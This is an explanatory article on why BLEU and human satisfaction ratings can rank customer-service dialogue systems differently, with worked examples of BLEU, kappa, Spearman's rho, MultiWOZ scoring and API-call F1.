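# Why BLEU and human satisfaction ratings can rank task-oriented dialogue systems differently

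## What a customer-service dialogue system does and how people rate it

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as booking a flight or tracing a refund. The most familiar example is the chat window on a bank's or shop's website. Researchers often compare these systems with automatic scores. BLEU, one of the best known, measures how many short runs of words a system's reply shares with a reply that a human employee wrote at the same point in the conversation. Other scores count how often the system sent the right request to the company's software. Companies and some researchers also ask people what they think of the systems. Automatic scores and human ratings can rank the same systems differently, which makes it harder to choose between them. A report that people preferred one system can also refer to any of several quite different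 measurements.

### One contact from question to reply

A customer who has returned a pair of headphones might type "When will I get my $40 back?" into a shop's chat window. The system has to work out that she wants the status of a refund, and which order she means. It then makes an API call, a structured request to other software with a function name and arguments, such as `get_refund_status(order_id="7731")`. The shop's order software returns a record showing a $40 refund issued on Tuesday and due by Friday. The system then replies, "You should have the $40 on your card by Friday," and the customer leaves, asks something else or demands a person.

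The customer sees only the messages. *τ-bench* (2024) tests systems that staff the service desk of an airline or an online shop, and there too the user never sees the traffic between the system and the database, in which each call usually consists of a tool name and its arguments. A customer therefore can't tell a date that came from her record from one the system made up, because both read equally well.

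How the system turns a question into a reply depends partly on its age. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021) describes the scripted bots that customer-service staff build on commercial platforms. The builder lays out the steps, the inputs a customer may give at each one and the system's response. Any input outside the script is a problem, such as an entry other than 1 or 2 at a step that offers 1 for English and 2 for Spanish. For many research systems, developers instead trained a model on recorded conversations to produce the employee's next message, and sometimes the next API call, from everything that came before.

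A current system is more likely to be a language-model agent with tools. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes several that answer customers of Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The model receives written instructions and a description of each function it may call. It calls a function, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer or needs something from the customer. The model decides which steps to take, within limits such as Nubank's compulsory compliance checks, whereas in a scripted workflow the developer sets the steps in advance. The bank's card-delivery agent has only three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, check where a card is, and order a replacement.

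One way to test a system that learned from stored dialogues is to hide the employee's reply, have the system write its own, and compare the two. The hidden human reply is called the reference response. If the employee in the refund case wrote "We issued your refund on Tuesday, please allow three days," the two replies would agree on the facts but share only the words "on" and "your". Higgins and colleagues trace the idea back to work from 1990, which scored systems by the portion of their answers that matched a prepared key. They note a known weakness of this method, which is that a key fits only one system, one subject area and one way of conducting the conversation. The method is even less suited to an agent, which may ask for an order number where the employee did not. From then on, the customer's stored messages no longer respond to what the agent said.

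Comparing replies in this way is a form of offline evaluation, which tests a system on stored or simulated conversations. Online evaluation measures a system on live contacts. Its most rigorous form is the A/B test, which assigns customers at random to two versions and compares the outcomes. At Nubank, a new version must match or beat the current one offline before the company tests it online with 1 to 5 percent of customers.

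### Who does the rating

In research, human ratings often come from outside raters who read a transcript. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had five crowd workers read each of 40 dialogues. The workers scored three single replies from a dialogue, then scored the whole dialogue on a new page, without being able to return to the previous one. The method is cheap, and raters can judge competing systems on the same customer message, but the raters are not the customers who need the problem solved.

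How much that matters seems to depend on what the reader has to judge. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people used Amazon's Alexa assistant to pursue 30 set goals and rated it during the conversations. Annotators then rated the same exchanges. For single replies, the annotators' average rating correlated 0.76 with the users' own ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When both groups judged the interaction so far, the correlation fell to 0.36, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another either. Eight users is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible, because a reader can check from the text whether a reply about a refund answers the question but can't as easily tell how the customer feels after the third such reply.

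A single outside rater is also unreliable. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected about five ratings for each of 200 conversations about which film to watch. Differences between the conversations accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in single satisfaction ratings. The rest came from some raters being stricter than others, and from noise. Averaging five raters raised the figure to 69 percent, so it's worth checking how many raters contributed to a published average.

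Test users hold the conversation themselves, on an invented errand. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, all with the same agent, and gave them a survey afterwards. One question was whether the task had succeeded. Others covered the interaction, such as how efficient and how human it felt and whether the person would use the agent again. τ-bench also has an automatic verdict: the database must end up in exactly the right state, and the replies must contain the required information. (Nothing in the database changes when a customer merely asks about a refund, so there the verdict would hang on whether the reply contained the right date.)

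Test users counted as successes 70.6 percent of the conversations that had failed the automatic check, and they judged 33 percent of those that had passed to be failures or only partial successes. Either verdict can be wrong. The users could not see the database, and the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that people given a set errand tend to forget its details and then misjudge whether they completed it. The automatic check accepts only one end state, and later audits found faulty tasks and faulty scoring in the version of τ-bench that Zhou and colleagues used.

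Only real customers have something at stake, such as a refund, and few of them answer surveys. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports ratings for 537 of 8,880 contacts at a consumer-goods firm, about 6 percent. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) reports ratings for 5.55 percent of 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform. The customers who answer are not a random sample. Some datasets also combine ratings from users and experts. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), expert annotators rated every turn of 3,129 Alexa conversations, while the users rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5. "Human evaluation" on such data could refer to either set of ratings.

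### What the question asks

Ratings depend as much on how the question is worded as on who answers it. If a customer asks about a late refund and the system replies, "Sorry about the wait, refunds can take a little while," the reply is appropriate because it fits her message, but hardly useful because it gives no date. "By Friday" would be useful if true, but if the system looked up the wrong order, the task has failed however helpful the reply seemed. Satisfaction, meaning how the customer feels about the contact, may not match any of these judgments. She may resent a polite, correct answer because she hoped for the money today, or be happy with a wrong one.

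Some satisfaction scales deliberately combine task success and efficiency. The 40 annotators in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) gave a 3 when the system partly met the request or explained how the user could get it met, a 4 when it met the request with surplus information or extra turns, and a 5 when it met the request completely and efficiently.

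Real customers don't follow such a scale. Hong and Potteiger had a language model, GPT-4.1, estimate each customer's satisfaction from the transcript, then read all 83 chats where the estimate differed from the customer's own rating by two or more points. When the estimate was too low, the customer usually had an unresolved problem but didn't blame the chat for it. One customer whose free sample had never arrived got a case number and a promise of a response within two working days, and rated the chat 5. When the estimate was too high, the assistant had usually been fluent and courteous but had only partly done what the customer needed. A customer who asked where to buy a 1.8-kilogram pack kept getting general guidance and rated the chat 1, while the model had estimated 4. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software did the scoring, and sorting transcripts by cause takes some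 judgement. But they are reporting their own product's errors, and the examples they quote are clear.

Raters don't always judge each quality separately, even when asked about each one. Müller and colleagues had raters score 18 items, and the answers on accuracy, usefulness, trust and satisfaction largely reflected one general impression of the conversation, which psychologists call a halo effect. The raters were judging transcripts of two people discussing films, so the effect may be weaker when success is easy to check, as with a refund date.

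Researchers have not agreed on which questions to ask users. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, systematically reviewed 122 studies and counted 109 different qualities that researchers had set out to measure. Satisfaction came up most often. Some studies defined it as whether the system met the user's expectations, others in terms of usefulness and ease of use. One study asked for a single rating from 0 to 5, another used four questions and a third used six. Every study that surveyed people about correctness used only one question. In one case the question was how "relevant/correct" the answer was, which left no good option for a rater who found it relevant but wrong. Few studies defined their terms. Researchers also used automatic scores inconsistently, with BLEU serving as a measure of more than five different qualities, including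 fluency.

The review's main search ended in December 2021, before language-model agents became dominant. Braggaar and colleagues also excluded papers that used only BLEU or F1 scores, so if anything their sample leans towards researchers who had thought about evaluation.

### CSAT, tNPS and self-service rate

Companies use a few standard measures but don't always calculate them the same way. CSAT (customer satisfaction) comes from a survey after the contact, which typically asks a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?" on a five-point scale. Microsoft's *Analyze copilot performance and usage in Copilot Studio* defines CSAT as the average score over the sessions in which the customer responded. Other companies report the share of respondents who chose 4 or 5. These two calculations can rank the same chatbots differently. If five customers give one chatbot 5, 5,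 5, 1 and 1, its average is 3.4 and 60 percent are satisfied. If five others give a second chatbot 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3, its average is 3.8 but 40 percent are satisfied.

For the transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS), the company instead asks customers right after a support contact how likely they are to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it can range from −100 to +100. If 50 percent answer 9 or 10 and 30 percent answer 6 or less, the score is +20.

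Either survey has to make clear what the customer is rating. Braggaar and colleagues invent a chat in which a bot fails to understand a request to return some shoes, says it cannot help, and passes the customer to an employee with an estimated wait of ten minutes. The employee solves the problem and the customer says thank you. If asked a single satisfaction question at that point, the customer would probably give a good mark that the bot did not deserve. Braggaar and colleagues recommend separate questions about the bot and about the whole contact. Nubank likewise measures tNPS separately for its AI agents and its human experts.

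The self-service rate is the share of contacts that customers settle without a human agent, and measuring it requires no survey. Higgins and colleagues describe a similar measure, the containment rate, as one of the most common in industry but rare in research, where most systems have no human agents to hand over to. It is hard to decide which contacts count as settled. A customer who gives up and closes the window never reaches a human agent, so a company that counts only handovers will treat her contact as settled. Under the definitions in Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, a session is resolved if the customer answers yes to the closing survey or leaves without answering it. A session therefore counts as resolved even if the customer reads "by Friday", ignores the survey and phones the shop five minutes later.

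Gupta and colleagues point out that tNPS and the self-service rate usually trade off against each other. If the agent transfers every difficult or angry customer to a human, it keeps only the easy cases, so its tNPS rises while its self-service rate falls. A gain in one metric therefore means little unless the other is also reported.

### Agreement between raters and between rankings

Before anyone averages ratings, it is worth checking that the raters mean the same thing by them. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

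κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two raters mark 100 replies as appropriate or not appropriate. Each calls 70 appropriate, and they agree on 80, so p_o is 0.80. By chance alone, both would say "appropriate" 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time and "not appropriate" 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

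Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. When Braggaar and colleagues had two people sort 64 papers into keep and discard, the pair agreed on 51, about 80 percent, but kappa was 0.491. Gupta and colleagues used kappa to compare LLM judges, which are language models that grade conversations against written criteria. They take values above 0.8 as grounds for confidence, but one pair of judges had a kappa of 0.00 because one model had given every conversation the same label.

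Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which is wrong for satisfaction scales. Weighted kappa penalises wider gaps more heavily. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, uses it to compare human satisfaction ratings with automated ones. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Siro and colleagues had five raters judge each dialogue, and agreement on overall impression was 0.412 even though the raters were given written definitions and examples.

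Asking whether two scores put things in the same order calls for another tool, Spearman's rho. Rank the systems by each score, take the difference d between each system's two ranks, and compute rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems (the formula assumes no ties). Five made-up systems show how it behaves:

| System | BLEU (0 to 100) | Rank | Mean human rating (1 to 5) | Rank | d² |
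|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 1 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 28 | 2 | 3.7 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 21 | 4 | 3.1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 12 | 5 | 4.4 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so rho is 1 − 120/120, which is 0. Human ratings and BLEU put A, B, C and D in the same order, but the correlation is still zero because the fifth system ranks first in human ratings and last in BLEU. A comparison this small can also produce a high correlation by chance, since five systems would give a rho of 0.8 or more about one time in 15 even if the two scores were unrelated.

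Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so E's large distance from the others in BLEU affects the result. For the same table, Pearson's correlation is −0.35. Spearman's rho uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of one BLEU point counts as much as a gap of ten.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether two raters give the same scores. If one rater always scores a point below another, rho is 1 even though they never agree. Scores can also be close when the correlation is modest. On 81 longer surveys, Hong and Potteiger's model came within one point of the customer's overall rating 94 percent of the time, yet rho was only 0.54, because ratings that bunch together are easy to approximate but hard to put in order. Their main result, a rho of 0.65 on 385 rated chats, measures how well the model orders individual conversations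 at one company. It does not show whether the model would rank rival chatbots as customers do, since errors on single chats may cancel out in a system's average or may all favour the same system.

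## How to compute BLEU for dialogue responses

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) devised BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") at IBM to score machine translation. Human judges were slow and expensive, and developers needed a score they could recompute after every change to a system. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches a professional translator's version of the same text. Dialogue researchers use the same formula to compare a system's response with a reference response.

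### The formula

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "By Friday 9 May" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

p_n = n-grams in the replies that match the reference / all n-grams in the replies

BLEU counts an n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This rule, called clipping, prevents a system from raising its precision by repeating a matching n-gram. For example, if the reference contains "friday" once, the reply "friday friday friday friday" has a 1-gram precision p_1 of 1/4 with clipping, because only one of its four words counts, and 1 without it.

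Precision alone would favour very short replies, since a system that writes three safe words has few chances to be wrong. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the total length of the replies, c, and the total length of the references, r:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

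*TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes a fast way to compute BLEU during model training, gives the general form with a separate weight for each n. Nearly everyone uses equal weights and stops at n = 4. Because BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions, one low precision lowers the score much more than it would lower an ordinary average, and a single precision of 0 makes the score 0. Replies that are too long are not penalized separately, but every extra word that doesn't match the reference lowers the precisions.

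### Two replies about a refund

Suppose the employee told the customer with the headphones: "your refund of 40 dollars will arrive by friday 9 may". Lower case and no punctuation leave only the words to count. Two systems answer the same customer:

- Reply A: "your refund of 40 dollars will arrive by friday 2 may"
- Reply B: "we have sent the 40 dollars back and you should see it by friday 9 may"

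Reply A has the employee's wording and the wrong date. Reply B has the right date in different words.

Reply A has 11 words, and only "2" is missing from the reference, so p_1 is 10/11. Two of its ten 2-grams contain the wrong number ("friday 2" and "2 may"), so p_2 is 8/10. Two of its nine 3-grams and two of its eight 4-grams also contain "2".

Six of Reply B's 16 words occur in the reference ("40", "dollars", "by", "friday", "9" and "may"). Four of its 2-grams match ("40 dollars", "by friday", "friday 9", "9 may"), along with two 3-grams ("by friday 9", "friday 9 may") and one 4-gram ("by friday 9 may").

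| | Reply A (wrong date) | Reply B (right date) |
|---|---|---|
| p_1 | 10/11 | 6/16 |
| p_2 | 8/10 | 4/15 |
| p_3 | 7/9 | 2/14 |
| p_4 | 6/8 | 1/13 |
| Product of the four | 0.424 | 0.0011 |
| Fourth root | 0.807 | 0.182 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.18 |

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, A scores 81 and B scores 18. A scores higher even though its wrong date would send the customer to her bank a week early, because BLEU counts that date as only one wrong word in eleven.

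A system that replied only "by friday 9 may" would have a precision of 1 for all four n-gram lengths. Because the reply has four words and the reference has 11, the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 11/4), or 0.17, so its BLEU is also 0.17, just under reply B's.

### One reply or a whole test set

The sums in the formula run over a whole test set, so we total a system's matches and n-grams across all its replies before dividing. If replies A and B were one system's answers to two customers who had the same reference, the pooled precisions would be 16/27, 12/25, 9/23 and 7/21, and the corpus-level BLEU would be 0.44. The average of the two separate scores is 0.49. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so a paper that reports one can't serve as a baseline for a paper that reports the other.

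*Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020), a practical guide for translation researchers, takes the strict view that BLEU is properly defined only for a whole corpus. Single sentences very often score 0 because no 4-gram matches, and this happens constantly in dialogue. The chatbot's "You should have the $40 on your card by Friday" shares no 2-gram with the employee's "We issued your refund on Tuesday, please allow three days", so its BLEU score is 0, the same as for a reply about the weather.

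Smoothing avoids the zeros by giving some credit where there were no matches. The best-known scoring program, sacreBLEU, offers three ways of doing it, and sacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, the file that holds the calculation, credits them to Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. If the program splits the text only at spaces, the $40 reply scores as follows:

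| Smoothing | What it does | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none | leaves zeros alone | 0 |
| floor | counts a zero as 0.1 of a match | 0.025 |
| exp (the default) | counts the first zero as 1/2 of a match, the next as 1/4, then 1/8 | 0.050 |
| add-k | adds 1 to the matches and to the total for every n above 1 | 0.129 |

For the same two sentences, the largest smoothed score is five times the smallest. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* warns that smoothing also introduces easily overlooked biases. In a corpus of thousands of replies, some 4-gram will match, so the choice of smoothing method hardly matters.

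"You are welcome" has three words and therefore no 4-gram, so sacreBLEU's default settings give it a sentence-level score of 0 even when the reference reply is identical. The `effective_order` option, which is recommended in the code for sentence-level scores, limits BLEU to n-grams short enough to fit in the reply. Without it, a search for a chatbot's bad answers by sentence-level BLEU will turn up many polite closings.

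### One reference or several

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to be used with several reference translations of each sentence, because professional translators word the same sentence differently. sacreBLEU counts an n-gram in the reply as a match if it occurs in any reference, up to the largest number of times it occurs in a single reference. For the brevity penalty, it uses the reference whose length is closest to the reply's.

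A second reference can change a dialogue score a lot. Suppose another employee would have written "we have sent the 40 dollars back and it should arrive by friday 9 may". With both references, reply B's precisions become 14/16, 10/15, 8/14 and 6/13, and its BLEU rises from 0.18 to 0.63. Reply A stays at 0.81 because neither employee wrote "2". The gap is much smaller, but reply A still scores higher despite its wrong date.

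The effect is smaller on real corpora, but still large compared with the differences researchers publish. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018), which introduced sacreBLEU, reports that one English-to-Finnish system in the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation contest scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Post adds that Arabic and Chinese test sets with four references produced scores in the high 40s, which gave people the impression that systems for those languages were far better than others.

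Stored customer-service conversations normally contain one reply per turn, the one the employee sent. A company that wants several reference replies per turn must pay people to write the others, and should then give every turn the same number, because a missing reference can change the score. In the sacreBLEU documentation's toy example of three sentences with two references each, removing one reference from one sentence lowers the score from 48.53 to 29.44.

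### Tokenisation and letter case

BLEU scores depend on tokenisation, the step that splits text into units, and on how the program treats capitals. Tokenisation determines whether "May." at the end of a sentence is the same unit as "May", and whether "$40" is one unit or two. If a system replied "Your refund of 40 dollars will arrive by Friday 9 May" and the reference were the same sentence in lower case, a case-sensitive BLEU would count "Your", "Friday" and "May" as errors and give the reply 0.59, well below the 0.81 for the lower-case reply with the wrong date.

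Post measured how much text processing changes BLEU scores in machine translation. He scored one system's output from the 2017 translation contest in 12 language pairs, with each of several common ways of splitting the text. Scores for the same pair typically differed by about a point, and for German to English by 1.8. He also replaced every rare word in the output and the references with the same "unknown" marker, which some research pipelines do to training data and could do to the references by accident. This raised the English to Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4 without improving the translation. Post reports that an early version of his own workflow altered the references and shifted his scores by half a point.

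His remedy was to take the references out of the researcher's hands. sacreBLEU expects ordinary text, as a reader would see it, and does its own splitting. It also prints a signature that records the settings:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

This signature means that the score was computed with one reference, case preserved, effective order turned off, the standard tokeniser for the translation contest (13a), exponential smoothing and version 2.0.0 of the program. To score replies against your own references, with one reply per line in each file, the command is `sacrebleu references.txt -i replies.txt -m bleu`. The output lists the total score and the four n-gram precisions, which are worth reading too. In the documentation's example, a translation system with a BLEU of 20.8 has precisions of 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 percent, so more than half its words match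 the reference but fewer than one in eleven of its 4-grams do.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers still copied BLEU scores from earlier work and compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs, often without giving the sacreBLEU signature. It also tested how preprocessing affects BLEU, using system output and references from the 2020 translation contest. Normalising the punctuation and splitting the words more aggressively raised the scores by several points.

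### Delexicalisation

Dialogue researchers add a step not used in translation, delexicalisation, which replaces specific values such as names, prices and times with placeholders. In *ESAinsTOD* (2026), a language model trained on 11 dialogue datasets at once first writes a delexicalised reply, with [value_name] and [value_stars] in place of the hotel's name and star rating, and then the full version with "University Arms Hotel" and "4-star". Delexicalisation lets a model learn how employees phrase an offer without memorising every hotel in the city, since software can fill in the values from the database.

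Delexicalisation can greatly affect BLEU. In the refund example, replacing the sum with [amount] and the whole date with [date] turns the reference into "your refund of [amount] will arrive by [date]". Reply A becomes the same sentence, so its BLEU is 1 even though its original date was wrong. Reply B becomes "we have sent the [amount] back and you should see it by [date]", which shares three single words and one 2-gram with the reference but no 3-gram, so its BLEU without smoothing is 0.

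A different placeholder style uses [amount] for the number only and has separate placeholders for the weekday, the day and the month. Under this style, Reply A still scores 1, while Reply B recovers all its old matches and returns to 0.18. The gap between the two systems has narrowed by 18 points on the 100-point scale, although their outputs are unchanged. The effect is smaller in a real corpus because many replies contain few values, but it works in the same direction for every reply that has them, since a style that leaves more units in the text gives BLEU more units to match. Tokenisation can add to the effect. A program that splits off punctuation may break [value_name] into several pieces, and any two placeholders will then match on their brackets.

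sacreBLEU's signature doesn't cover any of this. It records what the program did to the files it received, and delexicalisation happens before that. Two dialogue papers can therefore print identical signatures and still have scores that nobody should compare.

### MultiWOZ and its Inform and Success rates

Most published BLEU scores for task-oriented dialogue come from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 written conversations, 1,000 of them in the test set. In each, one person played a visitor looking for something such as a restaurant, hotel or train, and another played the clerk. Researchers have corrected the collection several times. According to *DarwinTOD* (2026), version 2.1 fixed 32 percent of the annotations of what the visitor wanted, and version 2.2 fixed errors in a further 17.3 percent of utterances.

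MultiWOZ papers usually report two more automatic scores besides BLEU. The Inform rate is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable entity, such as a hotel that meets the customer's conditions. The Success rate is the percentage in which it also supplied everything the customer asked to know, such as the phone number and postcode. ESAinsTOD computes Inform by searching the database with the system's own record of the customer's wishes and comparing the results with those the correct record would have returned. For Success, the usual scripts check whether the replies contain the placeholder for each item the customer requested.

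Many papers then add the three scores together:

Combined = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

Under this formula one point of BLEU is worth two points of Success. The weighting decides some comparisons outright, as four systems from DarwinTOD's list of MultiWOZ 2.0 results show:

| System (year) | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPTOD (2022) | 89.2 | 79.4 | 18.62 | 102.92 |
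| AutoTOD (2024) | 91.7 | 84.4 | 10.40 | 98.50 |
| ProTOD (2025) | 91.7 | 83.3 | 8.90 | 96.40 |
| AgentTOD (2025) | 95.27 | 88.95 | 21.77 | 113.88 |

AutoTOD, a language-model agent that worked without training on MultiWOZ, and ProTOD both beat PPTOD on Inform and Success. Their combined scores are lower only because their replies are less similar to the clerks'. Across the 13 earlier systems for which DarwinTOD gives scores on this version, Spearman's rho between BLEU and Success is 0.58. Without AutoTOD and ProTOD, it is 0.84. So the two scores agreed fairly well among systems that learned to write like the dataset, and including two systems of another kind weakened the agreement. Low BLEU doesn't imply high quality, though, since SGP-TOD, also among the 13, has a BLEU of 9.09 and the lowest Success.

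DarwinTOD took these scores from the original papers, which is common practice but a weakness. For UBAR, a 2021 system, it reports an Inform rate of 95.4, a Success rate of 80.7, a BLEU of 17.0 and a combined score of 105.05 on MultiWOZ 2.0. ESAinsTOD reports 85.1, 71.02, 16.21 and 94.27 for the same system and dataset version. The combined scores differ by almost 11 points, about the same as AgentTOD's lead over PPTOD. UBAR outranks PPTOD in one paper's table but trails it by more than 8 points in the other's.

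Some of the differences between papers come from whether the system sees its own earlier replies or the human clerk's when it writes a new one. When ESAinsTOD's developers switched to the clerk's replies, BLEU on MultiWOZ 2.0 rose slightly, from 21.48 to 21.87, while Success fell from 87.1 to 81.6. They explain that the model relies on its own earlier decisions and loses track of the conversation when someone else's replace them.

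### What happened when someone re-scored 13 systems

In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) re-evaluated 13 MultiWOZ systems under conditions as equal as they could make them. Seven were end-to-end systems, which have to work out what the customer wants from her words. The other six were policy-optimisation systems, which receive a correct record of what she wants and only have to decide what to say. Nekvinda and Dušek concluded that the scores in the original papers could not be compared directly because the systems' developers had prepared the text and computed the scores in different ways.

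Delexicalisation accounted for much of the variation in BLEU. Changing only the style of the placeholders moved a system's score by up to 2 points, and AuGPT and DoTS, two of the end-to-end systems, swapped places depending on the style. Two points matter because MultiWOZ systems mostly score between 15 and 23, and in the combined score 2 points of BLEU weigh as much as 4 points of Success. *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) had run into the same problem a year earlier. It scored every system with the delexicalisation scheme of MultiWOZ's creators, and two rival systems, SOLOIST and MinTL, came out slightly lower than in their own papers.

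In Nekvinda and Dušek's tables, LAVA has the lowest BLEU and the highest Success rate. This is stronger evidence than the copied scores of AutoTOD and ProTOD, because Nekvinda and Dušek scored all 13 systems with the same scripts. But LAVA is only one system, and its policy-optimisation task was easier than the task of the seven end-to-end systems. A program also computes Success, so these results don't show how BLEU compares with human ratings.

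Nekvinda and Dušek released their scoring scripts so that later papers could use the same ones. A company with its own conversations can likewise score every candidate system with the same script, placeholder list and frozen set of references.

### A checklist for reporting BLEU

- Give one corpus-level score for the whole test set. If you also report scores for single replies, name the smoothing method and turn on effective order.
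- Name the dataset, its version and the number of replies scored. Post found that one popular translation test set existed in two versions, of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and that many researchers didn't know which they had used.
- State the number of references per reply and who wrote them.
- Pass the program ordinary text, leave the references untouched and let the program split the words. Print the full sacreBLEU signature.
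- Say whether the text was delexicalised. If it was, publish the placeholder list and the code, and give a second score on the full replies with their real names, amounts and dates.
- Say whose earlier replies the system saw, its own or the employee's.
- Re-score the saved replies of every system you compare. Don't copy a score from a paper unless the dataset version, the references, the delexicalisation and the signature are all the same.
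- Run a paired significance test, which sacreBLEU includes. In its documentation, two translation systems at 26.6 and 26.7 are indistinguishable (p = 0.31), and each score carries a margin of about 0.6 or 0.7 either way. A small test set of customer chats will have a wider one.
- Report Inform and Success, or your own measure of whether the task was done, in separate columns beside BLEU. If you print a combined score, print its parts too.

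## How to compute precision, recall and F1 for API calls

The customer with the headphones can get a wrong date because the system misread the right record or because it looked up the wrong order. Scoring the API calls catches the wrong lookup, which BLEU can miss if the reply reads well. The scorer needs a list of required calls for each test conversation, usually taken from the calls the employee made or written by an annotator who reads the conversation.

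### Counting the calls

Comparing the system's calls with the list gives three counts:

- True positives (TP) are calls the system made that match a required call.
- False positives (FP) are calls the system made that match no required call.
- False negatives (FN) are required calls the system did not make.

The scores follow from these:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

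TP + FP is the number of calls made, and TP + FN is the number required. The quickest way to compute F1 is therefore to divide twice the number of matches by the sum of calls made and calls required. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.55.

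Suppose a test requires 8 API calls and the system makes 10. Of those 10, 8 have the right function name, one for each required call, and 6 of those 8 also have every argument right.

| | Matching the name only | Matching the name and all arguments |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 8 | 6 |
| False positives | 2 | 4 |
| False negatives | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.75 |
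| F1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Under full matching, a call with a wrong argument counts as two errors, a false positive for the call the system made and a false negative for the call it should have made.

### Choices that change the score

Matching by name alone gives full credit for looking up order 7713 when the customer asked about 7731. Wrong arguments are common enough for this to matter. *τ-bench* reports that, of 36 failures by a GPT-4o agent on its retail tasks, 55 percent came from a wrong argument or from wrong or missing information in a reply. When an argument was wrong, the agent had usually picked the right function. Name matching is still useful for diagnosis because a large gap between the two F1 scores means that the system often picks the right function but gets the arguments wrong.

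Full matching requires deciding which differences in the arguments count. "2019-03-01" and "1 March 2019" are the same date, but a scorer that compares characters will count them as a mismatch. Most scorers normalise values first, for instance by converting dates to one format and ignoring capitals. A sensible limit is to ignore only the differences that the receiving software would accept. In *TicketTalk* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2020), a study of a cinema-ticket assistant at Google, the model could write "tonight" or "nearby" as an argument because a separate adapter turned such words into a date or a place before the call went out.

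Parameter names should be matched more strictly. *Enhancing Performance on Seen and Unseen Dialogue Scenarios* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) shows a restaurant booking in which the model got every value right but wrote `city` for `location` and `party_size` for `number_of_seats`. It had learned those names from other services in its training data. Such errors affected about 20 percent of the turns in the paper's development set. A human reader would understand the booking, but software that expects `number_of_seats` may well reject it.

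Scoring also needs a rule for order and repeated calls. One common rule compares the two lists as multisets, which ignores order but counts repeats. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses this rule to find wrongful changes in airline conversations, comparing function names and normalised arguments. If a system issues the same $40 refund twice when the reference has it once, the repeat counts as a false positive, which a comparison of plain sets would miss.

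Ignoring order is usually harmless for lookups but can be wrong for calls that change data. In one airline task from the same paper, the agent had to upgrade a basic-economy reservation and then change its flights. It tried to change the flights while the ticket was still basic economy, which the airline's policy forbids, but a multiset match would accept that call. Splitting one call into two causes a similar problem. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can exchange items from an order only once, so an agent that exchanges one item straight away can't exchange the second, even though its first call has the right name and order number.

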